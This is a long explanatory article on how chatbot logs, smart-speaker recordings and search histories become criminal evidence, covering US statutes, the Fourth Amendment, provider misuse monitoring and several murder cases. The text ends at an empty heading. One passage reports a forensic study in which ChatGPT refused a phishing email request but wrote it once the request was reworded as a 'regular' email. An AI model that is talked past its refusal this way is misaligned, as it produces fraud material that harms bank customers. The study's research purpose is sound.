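# Conversations with AI assistants as criminal evidence, and the effect on misuse monitoring

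## What assistants record and how the record can reach a court

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out requests made in ordinary language. Voice assistants on phones and smart speakers spread in the 2010s, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok followed from late 2022. Most run on the company's own computers, so the company receives every question and usually keeps it. Police and prosecutors now look for these records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, lists arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism among the offences in which investigators have sought or used chatbot histories. The companies also carry out misuse monitoring, which is automated and human review of conversations to find use that breaks their rules or threatens harm. US law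 dominates the subject because the leading cases and the fullest public record are American, as Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*

### The copies one conversation leaves

In the vandalism case that the Congressional Research Service describes, the suspect had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. A question like that is stored in several places, and different people control the copies.

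One copy of a conversation may be on the user's phone or computer. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) tested how much the app leaves behind after it is deleted. They installed it on a single PC and posed as criminals. ChatGPT refused to write a phishing email from an invented bank, but wrote it when they asked for a "regular" email with the same details. They captured the computer's working memory before and after removing the app, and found traces of the email both times. The Windows registry, where the operating system keeps its settings, still held signs of the app after they removed it and shut down the PC. Investigators would have to capture the memory before anyone restarts the machine, and the team did not test encrypted drives. A registry entry is also much weaker evidence than a recovered message, because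 it can show that someone installed ChatGPT but not what they asked.

The amount stored on the device depends on the software. According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, files that a user uploads through ChatGPT's Mac app go to the cloud and not to the local disk. When someone runs a model entirely on their own computer, the disk may hold the only copy of the conversation. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) identifies where three popular programs for running local models leave traces: Ollama in a history file, LM Studio in a folder of saved conversations, and llama.cpp in the computer's ordinary log of typed commands. Because no company handles these conversations, investigators have to obtain the computer itself.

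A hosted chatbot shows users their account history on any device where they log in. Deleting a chat removes it from that history at once, but the company keeps its own copy longer. OpenAI and Anthropic both give themselves 30 days to erase it, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company may keep even a "temporary" chat, which never appears in the history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and a file saved separately from a chat remains after the chat is deleted.

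The provider's logs can also contain things that the user never saw. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, lists prompts and answers, intermediate text that some systems generate but do not display, event logs, and traces of the outside tools that a model used. The law protects content data (what the user typed, said or uploaded, and what the assistant answered) very differently from account and connection details, such as a name or network address.

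The provider creates a last copy only if its monitoring flags the conversation. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep flagged chats for up to two years and the scores its automated systems gave them for up to seven, so the chats a user most wants deleted can be the ones kept longest.

### Four routes to a court

The police can seize the device. Since *Riley v. California* (2014), they have generally needed a warrant from a judge to search the phone of someone they arrest, according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026). They don't need one if the person consents. The police say the windshield suspect handed over the passcode and agreed to the search. The owner usually knows about a seizure because the phone is gone. The chatbot company isn't involved and has no chance to object.

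Investigators can instead serve a legal demand on the provider. An officer or prosecutor starts the process, a judge approves any warrant or court order, and the provider reviews the demand and may resist it. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, and a subpoena or court order for other data. The demand must identify the account and the time period. Anthropic asks for "valid legal process" and reserves the right to reject vague or overly broad requests. xAI's equivalent policy is looser as written. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) calls it ambiguous because it lists subpoenas, court orders and warrants without specifying that content requires a warrant.

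OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to tell the user about a government demand, unless the law forbids it or an exception such as an emergency applies. The legal exception is wide. Prosecutors can ask a court for a non-disclosure order, which bars the company from telling its customer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Digital Sneak and Peek* describes such orders as routine, supported by boilerplate reasons and sometimes indefinite. A user may learn of the demand only when the chats appear in a prosecution.

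OpenAI still receives few government requests for user data relative to its hundreds of millions of users, but the number is rising quickly. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025, 62 of which led to disclosure. *Trust & transparency* lists 146 content requests in the first half of 2026, while requests for non-content data rose from 224 to 620.

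The third way a conversation can reach the police is proactive referral, in which the provider reports it to them or another authority without any government request. The provider alone decides whether to do this, with no judge involved. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets the threshold at "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" and does not commit the company to telling the user about a report. Christakis observes that the criteria, volumes and error rates of such referrals are almost entirely hidden from the public. Child safety reports are the exception. OpenAI sent 126,597 of them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for child abuse material, in the first half of 2026. A separate legal duty covers these reports, and many may concern uploaded images more than conversation, so they are a poor guide to how often companies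 report threats of violence. They do show that the number of reports a provider sends can far exceed the number of government demands it receives.

The remaining route is a civil suit, such as a divorce or an employment dispute. One side asks for the other's chats during discovery, the stage at which parties must hand over relevant documents, and a judge settles any disputes. The user normally knows about the request because they have to produce the chats. A litigant can also try the provider. In its published instructions for civil subpoenas, OpenAI (2026) requires them to come through a California court, promises to notify the user where legally possible and appropriate, and warns that it may object if the litigant has not first tried to get the data from the opposing party. Chats can also be disclosed when the provider itself is sued. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered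 OpenAI to give twenty million ChatGPT conversations to its opponents in a copyright case, and nearly all of the people who had written them were not involved in the suit.

### What the Stored Communications Act permits

The Stored Communications Act is the US statute of 1986 that governs when a provider must, may or may not disclose stored communications. Congress passed it partly because it feared that the Constitution would not protect messages on a third party's computer. Section 2702 forbids a covered provider to disclose the contents of communications and lists exceptions. Section 2703, set out in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, covers what the government can compel. In current practice it works as a ladder:

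| Instrument | What the government must show | What it obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation; no judge need approve it in advance | Name, address, session times, length and type of service, network address, means of payment |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | "Specific and articulable facts" giving reasonable grounds to believe the material is relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation | The same, plus other account records, but not content |
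| Warrant | Probable cause, under oath, before a judge | Everything, including prompts and answers |

The text of the statute protects content less than this table shows. Read literally, it lets the government obtain content with only a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order if the message has been in storage for more than 180 days, or if it is held by a service that stores or processes data for its customers. The government must then notify the customer first, unless it gets permission to delay. According to Best Lawyers, a legal directory, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails held by a commercial provider, and that the Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it allows warrantless access to content. That decision binds courts in only four states, but large technology companies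 adopted a warrant requirement for content everywhere, which Pfefferkorn calls standard. The warrant requirement for content therefore rests partly on company policy.

These rules apply to a chatbot only if its provider fits one of two categories that Congress defined in 1986. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, and a remote computing service stores or processes data for the public. Pfefferkorn argues that chatbot companies fit at least one. She notes that for more than twenty years courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though only a machine is at the other end, and have counted search queries and web form entries as contents. A prompt looks much the same, and the answer conveys the substance of the exchange just as directly. Her evidence that the government agrees is weaker. A Homeland Security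 agent cited section 2703 when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, but she concedes that the agent may have just copied an old email template. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of practitioners thought many chatbots probably fall within both categories.

The statute's rule for remote computing services covers material only if the provider holds it "solely" to store or process it and has no authority to read the contents to provide other services. A company that reads conversations to train models or look for misuse may not meet those conditions, though it could still count as an electronic communication service. If a court found that it was neither kind of service, the statute's warrant requirement and its ban on voluntary disclosure would not apply, and users would be protected only by the Constitution and the company's own promises.

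Several exceptions in section 2702 of the U.S. Code let a provider disclose content without being asked. It may do so to protect its own rights or property, or in a report to the child-safety clearinghouse. It may give the police content that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appears to concern a crime. It may also disclose content to a government body when it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A provider that runs software to find threats can hardly claim to have found them inadvertently, so it must rely mainly on the emergency exception to report threats of violence. That exception covers only communications "relating to the emergency", so police still need a warrant for the rest of the account.

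The same exception applies whether the provider acts first or the police ask for help, and it doesn't require the provider to disclose anything in either case. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests from authorities and disclosed data in one. Official statistics on such disclosures are limited. Another part of section 2702 requires the Attorney General to report to Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received data from under this exception, but that count leaves out data that providers give directly to local police.

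Private litigants have no comparable way to get the contents of chats from a provider. Didwania (2023), in *A Response to Professor Wexler*, reads the Act's ban on disclosing contents "to any person or entity" as barring subpoenas even from criminal defendants. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that the Act must allow them. If Didwania is right, a prosecutor with a warrant can get a witness's chats from the provider, but a defendant who thinks the same chats would clear him cannot. The Act does let a provider give private parties account records that don't include contents.

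Under section 2703(f), any government agency can also send a provider a preservation request while investigators prepare their legal papers. The provider must then keep the data it already has for 90 days, renewable once for another 90. No judge has to approve the request. It does not entitle anyone to read the data, but it can save data that the user deletes the next day. OpenAI promises to notify users of such requests only "when circumstances warrant".

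### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Officers conduct a "search" when they physically intrude on a protected place such as a home, or when they violate an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, a test from *Katz v. United States* (1967). A search ordinarily requires a warrant. The amendment does not apply to a company that reads its own logs unless the company acts as the government's agent. Courts can exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but they usually admit it if officers relied in good faith on a warrant that later proved defective.

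Before issuing a warrant, a judge must find probable cause, which means a fair probability, based on sworn facts, that evidence of a crime will be found in the place officers want to search. This is a higher standard than the relevance required for a section 2703(d) order. To search a chatbot account, an officer must give some reason to think that the account holds evidence of the particular offence. The fact that the suspect has an account should not be enough.

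A warrant must describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized, a requirement called particularity. It exists to prevent general warrants, which let officers search without specific limits. A warrant for a chat account can naturally be limited by user, dates and kind of record. These limits matter because someone's questions about a fire may be stored alongside a year of questions about their health and marriage. Reverse warrants are the hardest to reconcile with particularity because they name no suspect. They start from a place, search term or prompt and require a company to identify the users who match it. In 2024 another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that a reverse warrant for phone locations was a general warrant.

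Under the third-party doctrine, people lose constitutional privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company or another person. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976. Applied in full, it would cover every prompt, since the user chooses to type it and send it to the provider. The Court has since narrowed the doctrine for phone location records, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and again in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Neither case concerned the content of a conversation. *Warshak* concerned the content of emails. A prompt, like an email, is a written message that a company stores for its customer, but the company is also the prompt's recipient. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. The answer may also vary between products. The Perkins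 Coie panel warned that a user who connects outside plug-ins and layers of AI agents exposes the data to more companies, and so may have a weaker claim.

### Misuse monitoring and the shared log

Misuse monitoring begins with software. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, which sort text by type of risk, along with reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares uploads with the digital fingerprints of known illegal files. When the software flags a conversation, a trained employee may read it with the surrounding messages and the account's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, act on the account or refer the case for closer investigation. Most cases that go further stay between the company and the user and end in a warning, a restriction or a ban, which the user can appeal. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the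 second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 of those bans, or about 3 percent. That rate is weak evidence of accuracy, since many banned users never appeal and the company is judging its own decisions.

A reviewer can read a message in context only if the company has kept the context. OpenAI explains that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several, which gives providers a reason to store more and to connect what they store. Keeping and connecting more data also makes the record more useful to an investigator with a warrant. A court can demand the same logs that a provider uses to detect misuse, so a user who wants privacy from courts has to worry about what the provider keeps for monitoring.

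A provider can avoid the conflict by making itself unable to read the conversation. In May 2026 Meta introduced a WhatsApp mode that processes chats with its assistant inside hardware whose contents the company cannot read. A provider in that position has little to give the police or a litigant, but Christakis notes that it also cannot intervene when a user describes a plan to hurt someone.

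## 2011 to 2025: search histories and smart-speaker recordings in murder cases

A smart speaker also keeps most nearby speech from reaching the company that runs it, but its method is much simpler than WhatsApp's. It sends no audio until it detects its wake word. *Arkansas Prosecutors Drop Murder Case That Hinged On Evidence From Amazon Echo* (Arizona Public Radio, 2017) describes a death investigation in which police wanted to know what the Echo in the suspect's kitchen had recorded. The investigation began when the Echo, whose assistant is called Alexa, had been on sale in the United States for only several months. Prosecutors already had experience with search histories, the records of what people look up online, and had learned in a 2011 trial how badly wrong a count of searches could be.

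### What a smart speaker records

A small program on the speaker checks the sound from the microphone for the wake word, the word or name that starts a request, such as "Alexa". *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of smart speakers that start up by mistake, examined the model that an Echo's program uses to detect the wake word "Computer". The model took up less than two megabytes, and running it used about half of the speaker's processing time. A program like this can recognise only a few chosen words, so it can't follow a conversation. When it detects the wake word, the speaker connects to the company's servers, where a larger system works out the request and sends back a reply.

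After someone makes a request, Amazon's servers can hold an audio clip of it, a transcript, and the time it was made. Clips or transcripts may also be available through the Alexa app on the owner's phone. If a family talks for most of a day and gives Alexa twenty commands, there will be roughly twenty short clips and no recording of the rest of the conversation. The speaker doesn't record an argument or a scream unless something activates it first, so an empty log is weak evidence that a room was quiet.

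A smart speaker can also record by accident when it mistakes another word, or a sound from the television, for its wake word. It then uploads whatever people in the room say next. To reduce these mistakes, manufacturers now check the wake word a second time on their servers, and the speakers can ignore certain television advertisements by matching them to a stored acoustic fingerprint. The server check offers limited privacy because the company must receive the audio before it can reject it.

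Few people give a voice command during an attack, so investigators' best hope of a recording of the crime itself is often an accidental activation. Deliberate commands are more likely to show who was in the house and awake at a particular time.

### James Bates and Amazon's First Amendment objection

In the Arkansas case, it mattered a great deal who was awake. Victor Collins, 47, died in November 2015 at the home of his friend James Bates in Bentonville, after an evening of football and drinking. Bates told police he went to bed at 1 a.m. and left Collins in the hot tub with another guest, Owen McDonald. McDonald said he had gone home at 12:30. Bates called emergency services at 9:30 the next morning to report finding Collins's body. The medical examiner ruled the death a homicide, and court documents listed the cause as strangulation, with drowning as a secondary cause. Police arrested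 Bates in February 2016, and prosecutors charged him with first-degree murder and tampering with evidence. A voice command at 2 a.m. might have shown which account was true.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sided with Amazon, described how the police tried to get the recordings. They found the Echo while searching the house in December 2015 and served Amazon with a warrant for audio, transcripts and other text records covering 48 hours. Amazon handed over Bates's subscriber details and purchase history but refused to provide recordings or transcripts. A few months later, the police got a second warrant for devices they had already seized. They extracted data from the Echo and one phone but couldn't get into another phone because it was encrypted. They still wanted the material on Amazon's servers, and in December 2016 the state told the company that it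 would enforce the original warrant.

Amazon asked the court to quash the warrant in February 2017. It argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech covered both users' requests to Alexa and Alexa's answers. Amazon said the requests deserved protection because they can reveal someone's health or politics, and because people have a right "to browse and purchase expressive materials anonymously" (filing quoted in Fortune, 2017). It said the answers deserved protection because they may contain the books, music or podcasts that the user asked for, and because they are Amazon's own speech, just as search results are a search engine's speech. According to EFF, Amazon never claimed constitutional rights for the smart speaker itself, contrary to some early reports.

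Amazon concluded from this that a warrant based on ordinary probable cause was not enough. The police would also have to show a compelling need for the recordings and a sufficient connection between them and the investigation. EFF agreed, and thought the Bentonville police had shown neither.

The user's interest is the stronger part of this argument, because people who expect the police to read their questions may stop asking them. It is hard to see how the police stop Amazon from speaking by reading a reply that Alexa has already given. But Amazon still had to explain why a speaker's log should be harder to get than a diary or a private letter, since those are expressive too and police can seize them with an ordinary warrant. Bates agreed to the release of the recordings before a judge decided the point, the court cancelled the hearing set for 8 March, and Amazon gave the police what they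 had asked for. The case therefore left no precedent on whether an assistant's answers are protected speech or, if they are, what extra showing the police would need to make.

In the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Charges dropped in hot tub death*, the prosecutor, Nathan Smith, said his office had obtained no incriminating evidence from the Echo. He asked a judge to dismiss the charges, and the judge did so on 29 November 2017. Smith said Arkansas law required him to stop because the evidence could support more than one reasonable explanation. Several people had been at the house, and Collins and others had been very drunk. Bates's lawyer, Kathleen Zellner, said the case "fell apart on the medical evidence". The police department disagreed with the dismissal and wanted a jury to hear the case.

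So the murder case did not depend on the Echo, despite the headline on Arizona Public Radio's report. Investigators got more from a smart water meter at the house. Based on its readings, they alleged that someone had used an unusual amount of water in the middle of the night, which they took as a sign of cleaning up. The meter stored only quantities and times, not words. But heavy water use at a house with a hot tub can have an innocent explanation, and Smith did not think the evidence as a whole was good enough for a jury.

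### Recordings from the house: Verrill, Crespo and White

In New Hampshire, Alexa recordings did reach a jury. Christine Sullivan and Jenna Pellegrini died of stab wounds in January 2017 at the house in Farmington where Sullivan lived with her partner, Dean Smoronk. Prosecutors said that Timothy Verrill, who sold drugs for the couple, killed the women because he suspected Pellegrini of being a police informant. Verrill's lawyers blamed Smoronk. ABC13 reported that in November 2018 a judge ordered Amazon to hand over the house's Echo recordings from 27 to 29 January and information about phones paired with the device.

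According to Court TV, the recordings the prosecution got from Amazon captured Sullivan and Verrill asking Alexa questions on the morning of 27 January. The questions themselves do not appear to have mattered, but the recordings showed that Sullivan was still alive that morning and that Verrill was in the house. This was useful because the court documents, testimony and video disagreed about when the women died, placing the deaths anywhere between 27 and 28 January.

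The recordings could not show where Verrill was during the killings. The state could not prove that he was in the house then, Fisher reported from the retrial for the local news site InDepthNH.org. Security cameras at the house also showed him there earlier, as the only visitor in the hours before the murders, and one filmed him going back and forth between the house and the garage. Someone had covered or tampered with some of the cameras. The last video ended at 6:58 a.m., according to The Lebanon Voice, which covered an earlier trial in 2019. Alexa's log supported the camera footage and did not depend on the same equipment.

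That independence mattered because Verrill's lawyers attacked the cameras' time stamps. At the 2019 trial, Julia Nye pointed out that some of the times shown with the footage were wrong because evening hours did not appear in 24-hour form. The mistake was small, but a reader who took such a time literally would be off by twelve hours in a case about events over a day or two. Anyone who relies on a time stamp has to check both the clock that produced it and the format used to display it.

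The rest of the case against Verrill was physical evidence and his own conduct. Investigators found DNA consistent with his and Sullivan's on a bloodstained white cap, and his fingerprints on rubbish bags and tape. His brother testified that Verrill was due to meet a state trooper on 29 January but changed the number plates on his girlfriend's car and drove away. However, an analyst excluded Verrill as a source of DNA found on one victim's fingernails and ring.

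The 2019 trial had ended in a mistrial because the prosecution had failed to give the defence more than 500 pages of documents and 39 discs of recordings and other media. At the retrial, the jury acquitted Verrill of first-degree murder. It convicted him on two counts of reckless second-degree murder and five of falsifying physical evidence, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Statement on Guilty Verdicts in Verrill Double-Murder Trial* (2024). A judge sentenced him to 90 years to life for the murders. His appeal is pending. The New Hampshire Supreme Court heard from his lawyers on 24 November 2026, according to WZID's *New Hampshire Supreme Court hears Verrill’s appeal* (2026).

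Police in Florida hoped for a recording of the killing itself. Silvia Galva, 32, died in Hallandale Beach in July 2019 when the blade of a spear used as a bedpost went through her chest. Her boyfriend, Adam Crespo, said that she had grabbed the spear during an argument and that it had snapped. The NZ Herald reported that investigators asked Amazon for everything two Echo devices had recorded from the start of 11 July to the end of 12 July, a 48-hour window like the one in the Bates warrant. They wrote that Amazon's servers might hold "audio recordings capturing the attack". Such recordings would exist only if somebody had said the wake word during the struggle or another sound had triggered one of the speakers by accident. The passage quoted in the newspaper does not explain why the police thought either had happened.

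Amazon turned over multiple recordings, but AP's *Florida police obtain Amazon Alexa recordings in death case* reported that the company, the police and the state attorney's office would not say what was on them. Particle News, an aggregator that publishes machine-written summaries, has since reported that the recordings contained no usable audio. It is a weak source, but its claim is consistent with what is known of the trial, where forensic experts argued over the depth and angle of the wound and prosecutors rebuilt the couple's bed in the courtroom. The jury took less than two hours to convict Crespo of second-degree murder in August 2025. He received a life sentence that October, as Law&Crime's *Man who killed his girlfriend with a spear* reported.

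The recordings made closest to the time of an attack come from a case in which the killer's identity was never in doubt. In October 2022 Daniel White broke into the locked bedroom of his wife, Angie, at their home in Swansea, Wales, strangled her and cut her throat. He drove off in her car and then phoned the police to confess. Hardy reported in *Wife killer jailed for life with help of Alexa* that detectives found voice commands in Amazon's cloud storage that both husband and wife had given around the time of the murder. In one, White told the speaker to stop.

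White admitted murder, so the prosecution did not need the recordings to prove his guilt, and no jury had to interpret them. The prosecution used them to reconstruct the order of events for the judge, who would otherwise have relied more on White's own account. The BBC's *Daniel White strangled and slit wife's throat in their home* reports a life sentence with a minimum term of 20 years and 10 months. Life is the automatic sentence for murder in England and Wales, so the recordings could have influenced only the minimum term, despite Hardy's headline.

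### Search histories and the inference of planning

Search queries are more likely to reveal what is on a person's mind than smart-speaker commands, which are usually requests for music or a timer. Prosecutors have used search histories as evidence of knowledge and planning. A search about disposing of a body, made before anyone has reported a death, suggests that the person already knows about the death. It suggests that they planned the death only if they searched before it happened.

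A web browser usually saves a history on the computer's own disk, so police who have seized the computer can examine it without asking the search company for anything. Search companies keep records too, and police have used reverse warrants to identify unknown suspects from them. The browser's files are hard to read directly, so forensic software decodes them into a list of pages, dates and numbers of visits, and a jury normally sees that list.

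At Casey Anthony's 2011 trial in Florida for the murder of her two-year-old daughter, Caylee, the prosecution's evidence included a claim that someone had searched for "chloroform" 84 times on the family's computer. The software had got that number wrong. The error mattered because one search could be idle curiosity, while 84 would look like a sustained interest in using the chemical on somebody.

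The figure came from a program called CacheBack, whose designer, John Bradley, testified for the prosecution. The ABA Journal's *Casey Anthony Prosecutors Defend Their Ethics, Cite Misdirected Email on Software Issues* reports that he learned while testifying that another program had identified only one visit to the website. The other program was NetAnalysis, which The Christian Post says the sheriff's office had also used. Bradley then redesigned CacheBack. The UNC School of Government's *News Roundup* describes the new result as a single search that led to a single page with information about the use of chloroform in the nineteenth century.

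According to an earlier ABA Journal article, Bradley said he told a prosecutor and the sheriff's police about the error, but nobody told the jurors. The prosecutors defended their conduct and pointed to an email that had gone astray. The jury acquitted Anthony of murder, so the false count did not cause a wrongful murder conviction. But the police had run the second program in 2008, three years before the trial, so they had the correct figure when the jury heard the wrong one. Comparing the two results, or checking either against the raw browser files, would have exposed the mistake.

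The sheriff's office acknowledged in 2012 that it had also missed a search for "fool-proof suffocation", made on the day Caylee was last seen alive, because its examiners had not extracted the Firefox browser's history for that day. The search could not have shown who in the household typed it. But the jury, which had heard an exaggerated count of another search, never learned of this more damaging one.

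Searches played a much larger part in the trial of Brian Walshe in Massachusetts. His wife, Ana, disappeared on New Year's Day 2023, and nobody has found her body. Investigators said he had searched on his son's iPad for how to cut up and get rid of a body, according to CBS News' *Brian Walshe sentenced to life in prison for "barbaric" murder*, and they found other searches on a MacBook. Newsday lists "best way to dispose of body parts after murder", "how long for someone missing to inherit" and "can you throw away body parts", and pages about cleaning up blood with ammonia, bleach and hydrogen peroxide.

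Prosecutors matched these searches to what Walshe did next. The first searches came early on the morning of 1 January. WBUR (2025), a Boston public radio station, reported that, according to prosecutors, he went to several pharmacies and hardware stores later that day and bought heavy-duty cleaning supplies, a protective suit and a utility knife. Surveillance video showed a man who looked like him throwing what appeared to be heavy rubbish bags into a skip. The timing of the searches connected them to his purchases and made it very hard to argue that he had searched out of curiosity.

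Walshe's lawyers did not argue that. According to CNN's del Valle, they said he had found his wife dead in bed in the early hours, panicked, and made the searches over the following hours and days. Almost everything he typed about blood and body parts fits that story as well as it fits murder. The searches were strong evidence that he knew his wife was dead and wanted to conceal it, but much weaker evidence of how she had died, because on the defence's account they all came too late to show planning.

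To show that Walshe had murdered his wife and not only concealed her death, prosecutors needed a motive. They said he had begun to suspect in December that she was having an affair, and the question about inheritance also gave them a possible financial motive. The jury found him guilty of first-degree murder on 15 December 2025. He received a life sentence three days later, according to WBUR's *Brian Walshe is sentenced to life in prison* (2025). It is impossible to know how much weight the jurors gave the searches, but with no body to examine, they had less physical evidence of how Ana died than a murder jury usually has, and the searches filled some of that gap.

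### Amazon's 2025 change to voice recordings

Until 2025 some Echo owners could stop Amazon from receiving any recordings of their voice by turning on a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker process commands itself. In March 2025 Amazon emailed the people who had turned it on to say that it would stop working on 28 March (Jackson, 2025, *Do You Hear What I Hear?*). Since that date Amazon has required every owner to send recordings to its cloud.

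The change affected fewer people than the reaction to it suggested. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reports that the setting had existed on only three models, the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only for people in the United States who used their device in English. Other owners' devices had always sent their requests to Amazon. Amazon said it wanted to concentrate on privacy tools that work with generative AI features, which rely on the computing power of its cloud. It was about to release Alexa+, a version of the assistant built on generative AI.

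Owners can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings. The audio goes to Amazon's servers for processing, but the company says it does not keep it afterwards, so investigators with a later warrant should find no recording to collect. Owners have to trust Amazon more than they did under the old setting, because it must delete audio it has already received. Amazon's record gives some reason for doubt. In 2023 it agreed to pay $25 million in civil penalties over its storage of children's Alexa recordings, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in *Everything you say to your Echo will be sent to Amazon*.

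Declining to save recordings also turns off Alexa's personalisation features, including the voice ID that tells members of a household apart, according to The Conversation (2025). People who want Alexa to recognise them must therefore let Amazon keep what they say, and a stored command is more useful to an investigator when Alexa has already identified the speaker.

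## 2024 to 2026: chatbot logs in criminal prosecutions

Prosecutors use chatbot logs for much the same purposes as Brian Walshe's searches, but a log often gives them more evidence. A search engine takes a few words and returns links, while a chatbot answers in sentences and the user often replies, so the log can show what the person wanted to know next. In *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*, Levenson quotes Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity expert and lawyer, who thinks suspects are also unusually frank with chatbots, asking "very straightforward, very direct questions" because they expect the conversation to stay confidential.

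An early example is a 2024 murder trial in Virginia, where a conversation with Snapchat's AI was key evidence, according to Levenson. Later cases are better documented.

### The Washington Post's count of twelve cases

The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot. The true number is almost certainly higher, because much of the evidence that investigators and litigants collect never becomes public. If a suspect pleads guilty early, prosecutors may never have to present the chats in open court. Detectives may also use a chat to find a witness or a weapon and then rely only on that witness or weapon as evidence.

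A count of public cases may miss many investigations that use chatbot logs. OpenAI disclosed content to governments 62 times in the second half of 2025. Many of those disclosures may never lead to a charge, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But OpenAI is only one provider, and its figures leave out every conversation that police found on a suspect's phone.

The 12 cases also include civil suits, which make up two of the five that TechSpot describes. In one, a teenager known in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. He had asked the chatbot to explain a remark by his father about a million-dollar settlement. In the other, a former employer accused a tyre salesman in Michigan of taking its customers to a rival. He had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could retrieve deleted Yahoo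 emails, including by subpoena, and the employer argued that he had tried to hide evidence. A judge ordered him to pay legal fees.

The three criminal cases include those of Bradley Heppner, a financial executive who claimed legal privilege for his chats with Claude, and Darren Zhou, whose arrest in Florida followed a report by OpenAI. The third is Ryan Schaefer's, which appears below with other prosecutions in which the content of the log mattered:

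| Case | Charge | What prosecutors used the log to show | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Schaefer, Missouri | Property damage | Knowledge of the crime | Guilty plea, five years' probation |
| Darron Lee, Tennessee | Murder | Knowledge of the victim's condition | Charged |
| Hisham Abugharbieh, Florida | Two murders | Planning | Charged |
| Phoenix Ikner, Florida | Two murders, seven attempted murders | Planning and state of mind | Not guilty plea, trial due in June 2027 |
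| Jonathan Rinderknecht, California | Arson | Motive, state of mind and concealment | Mistrial, then convicted at a retrial |
| Aurora Tila's former boyfriend, Italy | Murder | Stalking, from the victim's own questions | Convicted |

### What examiners recover from a device

Police who have an unlocked phone may be able to open the app and read the chat history without special tools. Forensic examination matters more when the owner has deleted something or a court will want proof that nobody altered the evidence. The Windows experiment by Kankanamge and colleagues shows what such an examination involves.

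The team first copied the computer's disk and memory so they could examine the copies and leave the originals alone. They also calculated a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An examiner can recalculate the hash before a trial to show that the copy hasn't changed.

The traces of the fake bank email in the memory copy were the most revealing find on the machine itself, because they included ChatGPT's wording and the malicious link. But the team had invented the bank's name, so they knew what to search for. An investigator who doesn't know what the suspect discussed would have a harder time finding a few relevant lines in a copy of a computer's memory.

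A program called Autopsy arranged the files on the disk into a timeline, which could help investigators work out whether someone used ChatGPT before or after a crime. Network monitoring was much less useful. It recorded the computer contacting ChatGPT's servers, but it captures traffic only while it is running, so police can't use it to recover an earlier conversation. The published example shows the computer looking up a ChatGPT address but none of the words anyone typed.

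The team used ChatGPT's own export function to get prompts, user details and other data about the conversations in readable form. That requires access to the account, and the records come from OpenAI, so the data isn't really recovered from the device. A suspect who has deleted a chat from the account may therefore have removed it from the most convenient source but left fragments in the computer's memory.

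Schaefer and Rinderknecht both used phones, which this team did not test. In Rinderknecht's case, one of the most important exchanges survived because he had filmed his screen.

### Ryan Schaefer, Darron Lee and knowledge of a crime

Police accused Schaefer, a Missouri State University student, of damaging 17 cars, including their windshields, in a campus car park. He let them search his phone. According to police records described by TechSpot, shortly after the damage he asked ChatGPT how much trouble he was in and what would happen if he had smashed up several cars. He later asked, "Is there any way they could know it was me". He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and a judge sentenced him to five years of probation in July 2026.

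His first question about the cars was hypothetical, and by itself a lawyer might have explained it away. His last question is much harder to explain, because it makes sense mainly if he had done something the police might trace to him. Police must already have had some reason to approach him when they asked for his phone, so the chat did not identify him. It was close to a confession, written soon after the damage and before any officer had questioned him about it. He pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide how much the chat proved.

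Consent made this evidence easy to get. Michael Price, who directs litigation at the Fourth Amendment Center of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Post that "most people consent" to phone searches. The police then get the whole conversation without a judge first deciding whether they had probable cause.

Prosecutors in Tennessee have charged Darron Lee, a former professional American football player, with murdering his girlfriend. They allege that he consulted ChatGPT after she was injured. If they prove it, the log could show that he knew about her condition at a particular time, which would matter if he delayed calling for help. It would be much weaker evidence of who had injured her. Walshe's searches had the same weakness, so the prosecution in that case also needed to show a motive.

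### Hisham Abugharbieh, Phoenix Ikner and planning

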